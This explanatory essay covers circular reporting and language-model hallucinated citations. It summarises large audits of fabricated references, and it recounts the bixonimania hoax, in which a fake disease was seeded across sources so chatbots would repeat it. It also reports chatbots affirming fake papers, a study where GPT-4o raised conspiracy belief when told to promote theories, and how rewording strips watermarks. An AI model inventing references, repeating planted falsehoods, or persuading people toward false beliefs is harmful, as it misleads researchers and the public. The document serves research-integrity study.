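In July 2008, Dylan Breves, a student in New York, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up. Eric Randall reported in The New Yorker in 2014 that British newspapers and a university press book had used the name, and that the Wikipedia article eventually cited one of those newspapers, the Telegraph, as evidence for it. Anyone who checked the citation would have found a real article in a national newspaper that appeared to confirm the name.

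This is called circular reporting, or "citogenesis", after a cartoon in the webcomic xkcd. The coati case is easy to trace because Breves's name for the animal was new, so every later use must lead back to him. A made-up date for a footbridge would be harder to trace, because two people could arrive at the same wrong year independently. A nickname also becomes partly true once enough people use it, but the Tarn Mill footbridge opened in 1881 no matter how many guidebooks print 1874.

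### Counting papers that do not exist

Language models have made another kind of error common, the hallucinated citation, which is a reference to a work that does not exist. Naddaf and Quill describe an example in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned that a dental journal had cited him, but he did not recognise the reference, though its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. Hallucinated citations are easier to count than false claims, because an auditor can check whether a paper exists without deciding whether its claims are true.

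The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from the preprint sites arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

They first searched for each title in two large databases of academic work, which contained 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to set aside news stories and other non-academic items and to correct titles that the software had extracted badly. After a second search, 1.54% of references still had no match, and the researchers looked these up on Google Scholar.

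Some of the titles that still had no match belonged to real works that were obscure, translated or misprinted. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not label any single reference as hallucinated. They treated the unmatched rate just before ChatGPT's release as ordinary background error, and attributed any later increase to language models. If ε is the increase since November 2022, adjusted for changes in which journals people cite, and R is the number of references in a month, then

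hallucinated citations that month = R × ε

By August 2025, ε had reached 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science. That comes to about 12,700 hallucinated citations in one month. The researchers estimate 146,932 for all of 2025, but they projected the last months of the year from an exponential growth curve.

The method assumes that nothing else raised the unmatched rate after 2022. Two checks support the method. Assistants searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection, and the share that did not exist agreed with the estimates within the margin of error. Fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more hallucinated citations (correlation 0.44). Most affected papers contained a few invented references among many real ones, so a small group of wholly fraudulent papers cannot explain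 the increase.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published a second large audit as a letter to The Lancet. They found that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose about tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

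Both audits found that fabricated references are increasing, but they differ widely on how many there are. Topaz and colleagues found just over 4,000 in PubMed Central papers published over more than three years, while Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in the same archive for August 2025 alone. The main reason is probably that the audits checked different sets of references. As CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* explains, Topaz's team started from the identifier attached to each reference, such as a PubMed number, and compared the record it pointed to with the details in the citing paper. They could verify 97.1 million of 126 million references this way. An invented paper usually has no identifier, so many of the fakes were probably among the roughly 29 million references left out. The team's Lancet figures are therefore better evidence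 of growth than of the total.

Smaller audits of computer science conferences also give different rates. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counts a reference as hallucinated if the work doesn't exist or its author list is substantially wrong. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checked only titles, so it would have accepted a real title with invented authors.

| Audit | Papers | What counts | Result |
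|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Four archives, all fields | Rise in untraceable titles since 2022 | 0.21% to 1.91% of references, August 2025 |
| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed Central | References with identifiers that match no real work | 1 in 277 papers, early 2026 |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Four computer science conferences | Works that don't exist, or substantially wrong authors | About 1 in 20 papers at two of the conferences had two or more, 2025 |
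| Xu and colleagues | Eight computer science conferences | Untraceable or badly wrong titles | 1.61% of papers, 2025 |

Automatic checks also raise many false alarms. Xu and colleagues used software that flagged 2,530 references, and sixteen assistants reviewed them for about a month and confirmed 739 as invalid. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references. Confirmed cases at that field's main conference still rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

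### What an invented reference supports

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the Lancet analysis "simplistic" in comments to Retraction Watch. He objected that it does not separate references that matter to a paper's conclusions from those that don't. An invented clinical trial in a review of treatments could change what doctors believe, while an invented source for a commonplace remark in an introduction misleads hardly anyone about the subject.

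The same objection applies to the other audits, which count phantom references. A phantom reference provides no evidence, but the claim it is cited for may still be true. For example, a guidebook could cite a nonexistent engineering journal for the footbridge's correct opening date, 1881. The Lancet data suggest that most cases are minor, since 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. But in one paper, 18 of the 30 references appeared to be fabricated, and review articles had a rate 57% higher than other papers. Reviews also did the most to amplify the beta amyloid claim.

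Hosseini considers inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations of real works a bigger problem than phantom references. The beta amyloid citation network supports his view. Every paper in it exists, so all 675 citations would pass a check for phantom references, including the three that presented a mostly negative experiment as confirmation.

Invented references also distribute credit unevenly. Zhao and colleagues found that the authors named in them were 22.2% less likely to match a real researcher than authors in comparable genuine references. When the names did match, the researchers had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations, and the names were somewhat more likely to be men's. Papers with invented references came disproportionately from small teams and from researchers who had published little before.

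The genuine references in those papers also leaned towards prominent authors. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because chatbots recommended them. If so, language models could strengthen citation bias even when the references they suggest are real. A tool that favours well-known work would probably not have suggested the six critical papers on beta amyloid, which had few citations.

Moderation and peer review remove few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of hallucinated citations submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who screen for suitability and do not normally check reference lists. The researchers also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated ones remained in the published version. The second figure covers only preprints that journals accepted, so it excludes hallucinated citations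 in papers that reviewers rejected.

### Invented again or copied?

Forty papers can cite the same nonexistent article without having copied the reference from one another. Their authors may have used chatbots that each made up the same plausible title, or they may have taken it from one faulty source, such as a database. Only copying from paper to paper can create a cascade, because each appearance then makes the next one more likely.

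Suppose that an average of r later papers copy a phantom reference from each paper that contains it. If r is below 1, the reference ends up in an average of 1/(1 − r) papers, which is about 1.1 papers when r is 0.1 and 5 when r is 0.8. If r is 1 or more, it can keep spreading without limit. Better language models would reduce the number of new phantom references but not the copying of existing ones.

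Before chatbots, identical mistakes were good evidence of copying, since two people rarely make the same typing error by chance. Nair, writing for the editing company Enago, reports that a single misprint appeared 78 times in one set of references. Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury used repeated misprints to estimate that only about 20% of authors read the papers they cite, as Tay (2025) recounts in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*.

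The inference is weaker for language models, because models trained on similar text can make up the same title independently. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, and the share of invented references ranged from 14% to 95% across models. When they repeated the requests, some invented references came up again, but less consistently than real ones. The highest average stability score was 0.58 for real references and 0.23 for invented ones.

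Some widely repeated errors come from a shared source. Xu and colleagues found that 16 conference papers cited a paper on image recognition under the same wrong title, and Google Scholar listed 220 citations to that title. The "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference submissions, supplied the wrong title, and most of these authors may have got it there.

The most cited phantom reference from before chatbots probably also had a single source. "The art of writing a scientific article" had almost 400 citations by 2017, according to Retraction Watch's *The “phantom reference”* (2017), although neither the article nor its supposed journal exists. The publisher Elsevier had made up the entry to show authors how to format their reference lists, according to *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019). By then it had more than 500 citations. Many authors had probably left the example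 in by accident when they filled in the template, rather than copying it from one another.

The best-documented recent invented reference is "Education governance and datafication". Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, found it cited in a manuscript submitted to a journal he edits. The reference listed him as an author, but he had never written such a paper. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026), he describes searching for it online and finding the same title with different authors and a different journal. Tay counted 43 citations to one version on Google Scholar.

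A later study of this phantom, *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, examined 137 papers. According to a summary in Digital Humanities Now, it found that the references recombined real authors, journals, dates and keywords in predictable ways. Nearly 30% of the references were duplicates. An author who copies a reference will usually keep the journal and page numbers, so the many variants suggest that chatbots made up most of these references separately. The duplicates could have been copied, or chatbots could have invented the same reference more than once.

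Chatbots do not explain all invented references. Tay noticed that some papers citing the phantom reference were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Those papers came from poor-quality journals whose dates may be wrong, but people could also have created the reference by confusing two real works.

### How a phantom comes to look real

Google Scholar can make an invented reference more convincing once it is in print. When the search engine cannot match a reference to any document, it may create an entry for the missing work, marked as a citation, and count later references to it. Tay points out that a careless author who finds this entry sees a title, some authors and a citation count, much as they would for a real paper that isn't online. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear not to create such entries.

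Chatbots that search can make the same mistake. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the education paper. It said the paper existed and pointed to a web page, which was another article that cited the fake paper. A paid version sometimes recognised the reference as fake, after finding a social media post that exposed it. Xu and colleagues gave their 13 models 50 invalid references from published papers, and on average the models recognised only 23 as invalid. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, but any tool that treats a citation as proof that a paper exists will make the same mistake.

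These failures could produce an information cascade in the strict sense. A researcher who looks for a paper and can't find it has a private signal that it doesn't exist. If she sees 43 citations, decides her library's search must be at fault and cites the paper anyway, she has gone against her own evidence, as Carol did when she printed 1874. Later authors see 44 citations but don't learn that she couldn't find the paper.

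Most authors who cite invented references probably have no evidence about whether they are real, because they never check. In a survey of 94 researchers, Xu and colleagues found that 41.5% copied ready-made references without checking them. Of those who used AI tools, 17.3% cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Some evidence also goes unreported, since 44.4% of respondents asked about suspicious references said they would check them privately or ignore them.

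None of these studies measures how often authors copy a phantom reference that is already in print, and the largest audit is badly suited to finding out. In that audit, Zhao and colleagues counted a title as real if it appeared in at least three Google Scholar records, according to *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*. This rule keeps obscure but genuine works from being counted as invented, but it also excludes the phantoms that people have copied most, including the one with 43 citations.

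Zhao and colleagues found a steep rise since mid-2024 in works that Google Scholar lists only because other papers cite them. They see this as a sign that invented references are becoming established. But the paper in which an invented reference first appears can create such an entry by itself, so the rise does not show that other papers copied these references.

Xu and colleagues confirmed 739 invalid citations in papers from eight conferences. The ten errors that recurred most often account for 48 of these, and no other error appears in more than two papers. At least one of the ten is a garbled version of a real title, not an invented reference. The researchers traced only one clear case of later papers copying a mistake from an earlier one. Copying therefore seems rare so far, at least within these conferences, but most hallucinated citations are so recent that few authors have had time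 to copy them.

Other observations suggest that invented references spread more elsewhere. Andrew Heiss, a researcher at Georgia State University, told Rolling Stone that when he looked up bogus references on Google Scholar, he found dozens of published articles that relied on slight variations of the same made-up studies, and that other papers were citing those articles. Someone who cites such an article may repeat its conclusion without citing the made-up study behind it, and checking reference lists would then not reveal the problem.

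### Bixonimania, step by step

The invented eye disease bixonimania is the closest thing to a complete loop that anyone has followed from its origin. Its inventor, Osmanovic Thunström, made it traceable by giving it a name that had never been used before. She told Scientific American that she gave the disease's supposed discoverer a fake university because universities rank highly as sources, and that she spread the claim through several kinds of source so that AI systems would treat it as credible. Four documents with one origin would then look like independent reports, and the same evidence could be counted more than once.

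As further clues, the preprints thanked a colleague aboard the Starship Enterprise and credited funding to the Galactic Triad, Smithsonian magazine reports.

The first documents went online in early 2024, and chatbots repeated the claim within weeks. In April, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of these answers followed questions that named the disease, but others followed questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. The speed suggests that the chatbots found the claim through search rather than retraining.

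The journal later retracted the paper that cited bixonimania as real, and the preprint server took down both preprints. For a time, however, a search for the disease would have turned up a peer-reviewed source.

The experiment shows that each step is possible, even for a falsehood full of obvious jokes. It is less certain that the claim passed from the chatbots to the journal. The paper's mention of bixonimania may have come from a chatbot, but it could also have come from an ordinary search. If it came from a search, the chatbots and the journal made the same mistake separately.

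A single planted case also cannot show how often such claims spread. Many other falsehoods may have gone online in 2024 without any chatbot repeating them, and those cases don't get news coverage. Bixonimania also had an unusual advantage because no true page about it existed to contradict the false ones, whereas at least one newspaper contradicts the claim about the footbridge. Researchers cannot repeat the experiment with the same disease because the public record now includes news coverage of the hoax alongside the original claim.

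To estimate how often false claims spread this way, researchers would have to plant many of them, vary how many sources repeat each one and how much true evidence opposes it, and count how many reach a chatbot and then a journal. Doing this on the open web would add falsehoods to the public record. A closed collection of invented pages, like the one Shah and Ozgur built to test search, would avoid that harm, but it would need to include authors and reviewers as well as chatbots.

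## Can a wrong claim be dislodged once it is in the record?

The inventor of bixonimania could expose it herself, but most false claims have no known inventor. Someone has to publish evidence against them, and readers have to find that evidence and give it enough weight. Cascade theory and double counting have opposite implications for how much evidence this takes.

### One document against ten guidebooks

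Suppose ten guidebooks say the footbridge opened in 1874, and someone then publishes an old document that gives 1881. Like the others, it is 70% reliable. A careful reader knows that only the first two guidebooks added evidence, so her odds for 1874 start at 3.05 to 1, or 75%. The new document reduces them to

3.05 × 3/7 = 1.31, or 57%

One private document now outweighs the public evidence, so the next writer again prints whatever year her own document gives. Bikhchandani and colleagues call a cascade fragile if one more published signal of ordinary quality could break it in this way.

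A broken cascade can still re-form. If the next writer prints 1874, the old cascade resumes. If the next two writers both print 1881, a new one starts. If the first prints 1881 and the second prints 1874, the situation is the same as before they wrote. When 1881 is right, the new cascade wins with probability 0.49/(1 − 0.21), or 62%. A misleading document would overturn a correct cascade only 11% of the time, so correct cascades are harder to overturn than wrong ones.

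A reader who counted all ten guidebooks as independent hardly moves.

| New documents giving 1881 | Careful reader's belief in 1874 | Double counter's belief in 1874 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 99.98% |
| 1 | 57% | 99.95% |
| 2 | 36% | 99.89% |
| 5 | 4% | 98.6% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 30% |

Withdrawing a source has just as little effect on the second reader. If one of the ten guidebooks retracted its date, she would still count nine and be 99.95% sure.

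### What happens after a retraction

Later listeners in Music Lab partly corrected the early ones, but they could hear the songs for themselves. Most readers of a scientific paper cannot repeat its experiment, so they depend on journals to retract, or formally withdraw, papers that turn out to be unsound.

*Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications* (2025) cites a finding that retraction cut citations by about 60% compared with papers that were not retracted. But in biomedical articles, only 5.4% of the passages that cite a paper after its retraction mention the retraction, according to a 2021 study cited in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026).

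Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked a random sample of 397 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. Other works had cited 53% of them a year or more after the retraction. A few papers received a large share of these 2,210 late citations. One had 637, while most had one or none.

The evidence is mixed on whether the most-cited papers are the hardest to dislodge, as they should be if double counting were the main obstacle. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,181 citations of retracted papers on English Wikipedia. About 72% needed repair, because editors had added them before the retraction, or afterward without a warning. These lasted a median of 3.7 years, and longer if many academic papers had cited the work. But in the scholarly literature, highly cited papers lose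 more citations after retraction than others do, according to *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* Well-known papers may be copied more often, but more readers may also hear that they were wrong.

Citation counts can't show whether authors rejected a correction or never saw it. Wikipedia editors repaired citations sooner when an automated program, RetractionBot, had flagged them, which suggests that some editors hadn't known about the retractions. In *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology*, however, retracted papers with "retraction" in the title had no fewer later citations than those without it. Authors who copy a reference from an older paper would never see the new title.

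### Chatbots and withdrawn work

The chatbots that researchers tested in 2025 seldom warned readers about retracted papers. Mike Thelwall of the University of Sheffield and his colleagues had ChatGPT assess 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised serious concerns. None of its 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or concerns, according to The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*. The team also asked it ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true, and it agreed two thirds of the time, according to the University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors*. Some of those claims may be true, since journals also retract papers for plagiarism or duplicate publication.

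The training data explains part of this. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers and does not mention the retraction of 79% of them. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models, without search access, on 161 high-profile papers with well-publicised retractions, all made well before the models' training data ended. The models classified 82% to 88% of the papers as not retracted. When the title began with "RETRACTED:", they correctly identified the retraction in eight of nine cases.

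Searching helps AI tools deal with retracted papers, but not reliably. Hammer's *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026) tested nine free tools in mid-2025, giving each tool five tasks on each of 15 retracted papers. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five tasks right for eight papers. Three tools built for researchers didn't get all five right for any paper, perhaps because they rely on stored copies. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* reports that when one of the three, SciSpace, was asked whether a paper had been retracted, it replied that the paper did not discuss this.

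Models accept a correction when it is clearly labelled. Gracia took 59 serious errors that the European Union had later corrected in its laws, and showed five models the original and corrected passages side by side. Without labels, the models picked the corrected passage 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each passage carried its date and a note saying whether it was the original or the correction, the four larger models picked the corrected one 99% to 100% of the time, and the smallest did so 65% of the time. The labels made the task easy, and each error appeared only once, so the test doesn't show what happens when a correction competes with ten copies of the error. The results do suggest that many corrections fail because they never reach the model in a form it can recognise.

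### Before and after a correction

Journals have hardly begun to correct papers with hallucinated citations. According to Retraction Watch, by February 2026 publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the 2,810 papers in which Topaz and colleagues found fabricated references. Many of these papers were recent, so publishers may still act on more of them. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, want such papers retracted, while Topaz prefers a correction when the fake reference is incidental to the findings.

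The bixonimania hoax lasted about two years. After Nature described it in April 2026, several chatbots began to give corrected answers. The correction was far stronger than a single contrary document would have been, because news stories about the hoax soon outnumbered the four original texts and the paper that had cited them. Nobody appears to have asked the same chatbots the same questions on a fixed schedule, so it is hard to say how quickly or completely they changed.

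Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, ran a more systematic test. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about each false claim just before publishing a fact check, then asked again afterwards. In the first five months, at least one model made a major error on 33 claims before the fact check was published. Full Fact lists five claims that at least one model still got wrong after publication. It also lists one new mistake, in which Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani but then denied that he was mayor of New York.

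Several of the corrected answers cited Full Fact's own articles, so one prominent page was often enough to correct an answer. Other outlets may also have debunked the claims in the meantime. Google objected that the test used outdated models through a developer channel, and said its website consistently debunked the same claims. The false claims were also new and had had little time to be copied.

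### Models as correctors

Models can also correct people. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, recruited Americans who held conspiratorial views about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within days of each event, a model argued with them about their theory. Their belief fell by about 7 points more, on a scale from 0 to 100, than that of people who chatted about something else, and by about 6 points more than that of people who read a list of known facts. Two months on, those who had discussed the Trump attempt with the model were less inclined to see a conspiracy in a second attempt on his life, but the Kirk conversations had no clear effect on beliefs about a later shooting.

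Language models can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o without safeguards. It lowered belief by 12.1 points when told to argue against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when told to argue for it, and the difference in size between these effects was not significant. Ordinary GPT-4o did about as well as this version at both tasks. When it was told to use only accurate arguments, it became about two thirds less effective at promoting the theories but remained as effective at debunking them.

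The researchers then told the misled participants what had happened and had a model rebut the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. The false belief may have been easy to dislodge partly because it was only minutes old and participants had learned that everything supporting it came from one dishonest source. Most readers of the footbridge's five travel pages never learn anything comparable about where the pages' claims came from.

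The public record depends more on what people would publish than on what they privately believe, and debunking changed what they would publish more than promotion did. In an experiment with four newer models, the share of participants who would post in favour of their theory fell by 24 points after debunking. When told to promote the theory, no model raised that share by more than 9 points. These were mock posts, so people might behave differently on a real site.

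Finding mistakes in papers is harder than rebutting well-known theories. Thelwall asked three models whether articles in eight journals contained "clear errors" in their methods, and told them to leave out anything they were unsure about. Depending on the model and journal, they reported such errors in 58% to nearly 100% of articles. He checked 30 articles and found that some of the reported errors were not errors and others were real but trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Only two were plausible and serious, and they were too complex for him to confirm. An editor can learn very little from a warning that almost every paper receives. All three models date from 2025 and worked from text alone, so stronger models that can rerun an analysis may do better.

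Models that argue from the existing record also can't correct a claim that nothing in the record contradicts. If nobody had scanned the old newspaper, no model could have found the footbridge's real date by searching.

### Labels, watermarks and filters

Labels like those in Gracia's test show readers that a text is out of date. They would be easy to add, since publishers already release retractions and many official corrections in machine-readable form. However, travel pages don't get official corrections, so labels based on those records wouldn't cover them.

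A provenance label would instead show where a page got its claim, so readers could count five copies as one source. Models may not use such labels well. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, models favoured a repeated claim even when both copies carried the same user's name, so software may have to merge the copies before passing them to the model.

A watermark is a hidden label in the wording itself. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. A detector with the key then counts the favoured tokens. If g of n tokens are favoured, it calculates

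z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

A human text of 200 tokens would contain at least 130 favoured tokens less than once in 50,000 times, so a watermarked passage of that length is easy to identify. At the same rate, a watermarked sentence of 20 tokens would contain 13 favoured tokens, but a human sentence of that length would contain at least 13 about 13% of the time. A single copied sentence about the bridge is therefore too short to identify. Rewording also removes the watermark, and developers of freely available models can't make users keep it. Even a perfect watermark shows only that a model chose the words, and the date could still have come from the newspaper.

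Detectors that need no watermark can reduce re-entry by filtering AI text out of training data or search results. Bos and Bosi's threshold shows how much filtering their model society would need. Suppose 30% of pages are AI-written, and a detector misses a quarter of them and wrongly flags 4.5% of human pages, roughly the error rates that Visokay and colleagues estimated for English. Filtering would reduce the AI share to about 10% and discard about one human page in 22. On pages that mix languages, where the false alarm rate was 28.5%, it would discard more than a quarter of human writing. The filter would also keep errors in human writing, such as the wrong date in the local historian's guidebook.

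### Archives and reference checks

Text from before late 2022 contains almost no chatbot output, so an archive of it preserves evidence that later copies can't have contaminated. A search tool that gave extra weight to the oldest source for a date might bring up the scanned newspaper. Including old text in the data used for retraining also slows the loss of rare content.

Archives also preserve old mistakes. Gracia looked for 2,082 corrections to EU laws in a legal training collection that held the laws as first published, and 95.5% of the errors were still there. In one French text, companies must keep certain records for "at least one year", but the corrected law requires two. Archives therefore need links to later corrections. They also can't help with anything that happened after they closed.

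Automatic reference checks compare each citation with databases of published work. Topaz and colleagues want publishers to run them before peer review, so that fake references are caught before others can copy them. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns articles with concerning references to their authors, and usually rejects those with more than a small proportion. People still have to review the results, because most of the references flagged in the computer science audits turned out to be valid. The checks also miss real papers cited for claims they don't support, which caused all the harm in the beta amyloid case.

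### Doubt and fresh evidence

Writers pass on more of what they know when they state their uncertainty than when they give only a date. Models seldom state theirs unprompted. When Gracia asked five models about the corrected laws without showing them any text, only one answer in 295 was that the model didn't know. In the conversations about the Trump shooting, where few facts were available, the model stressed what was still unknown more than it had with older conspiracy theories, and belief in the theories about the shooting still fell. The researchers didn't vary this emphasis separately, so they can't say how much it contributed to the fall. Hedges are easily lost as others repeat a claim, as the "may" in Greenberg's example was, and they don't stop readers from counting copies of a claim as evidence for it.

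Paying people to gather fresh evidence directly addresses the shortage of it. In the earlier example, a correct date was worth £100 to a writer and a trip to the archive cost £5, so nobody went once they were 95% sure. If a library paid £4 of that cost, writers would go to the archive until they were 99% sure. The argument for such payments is mainly theoretical, and they would tempt people to invent documents or resell old ones as new, so someone would have to check the documents.

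Bikhchandani and colleagues show that publishing one slightly better document before anyone has written can make the group less accurate, for the same reason that a slightly better-informed first writer can. The library would therefore do better to pay several people to search separately, and to publish all their documents together. Even then, readers who had counted ten guidebooks as ten independent sources would hardly change their minds unless someone also showed them that the guidebooks had copied one another.
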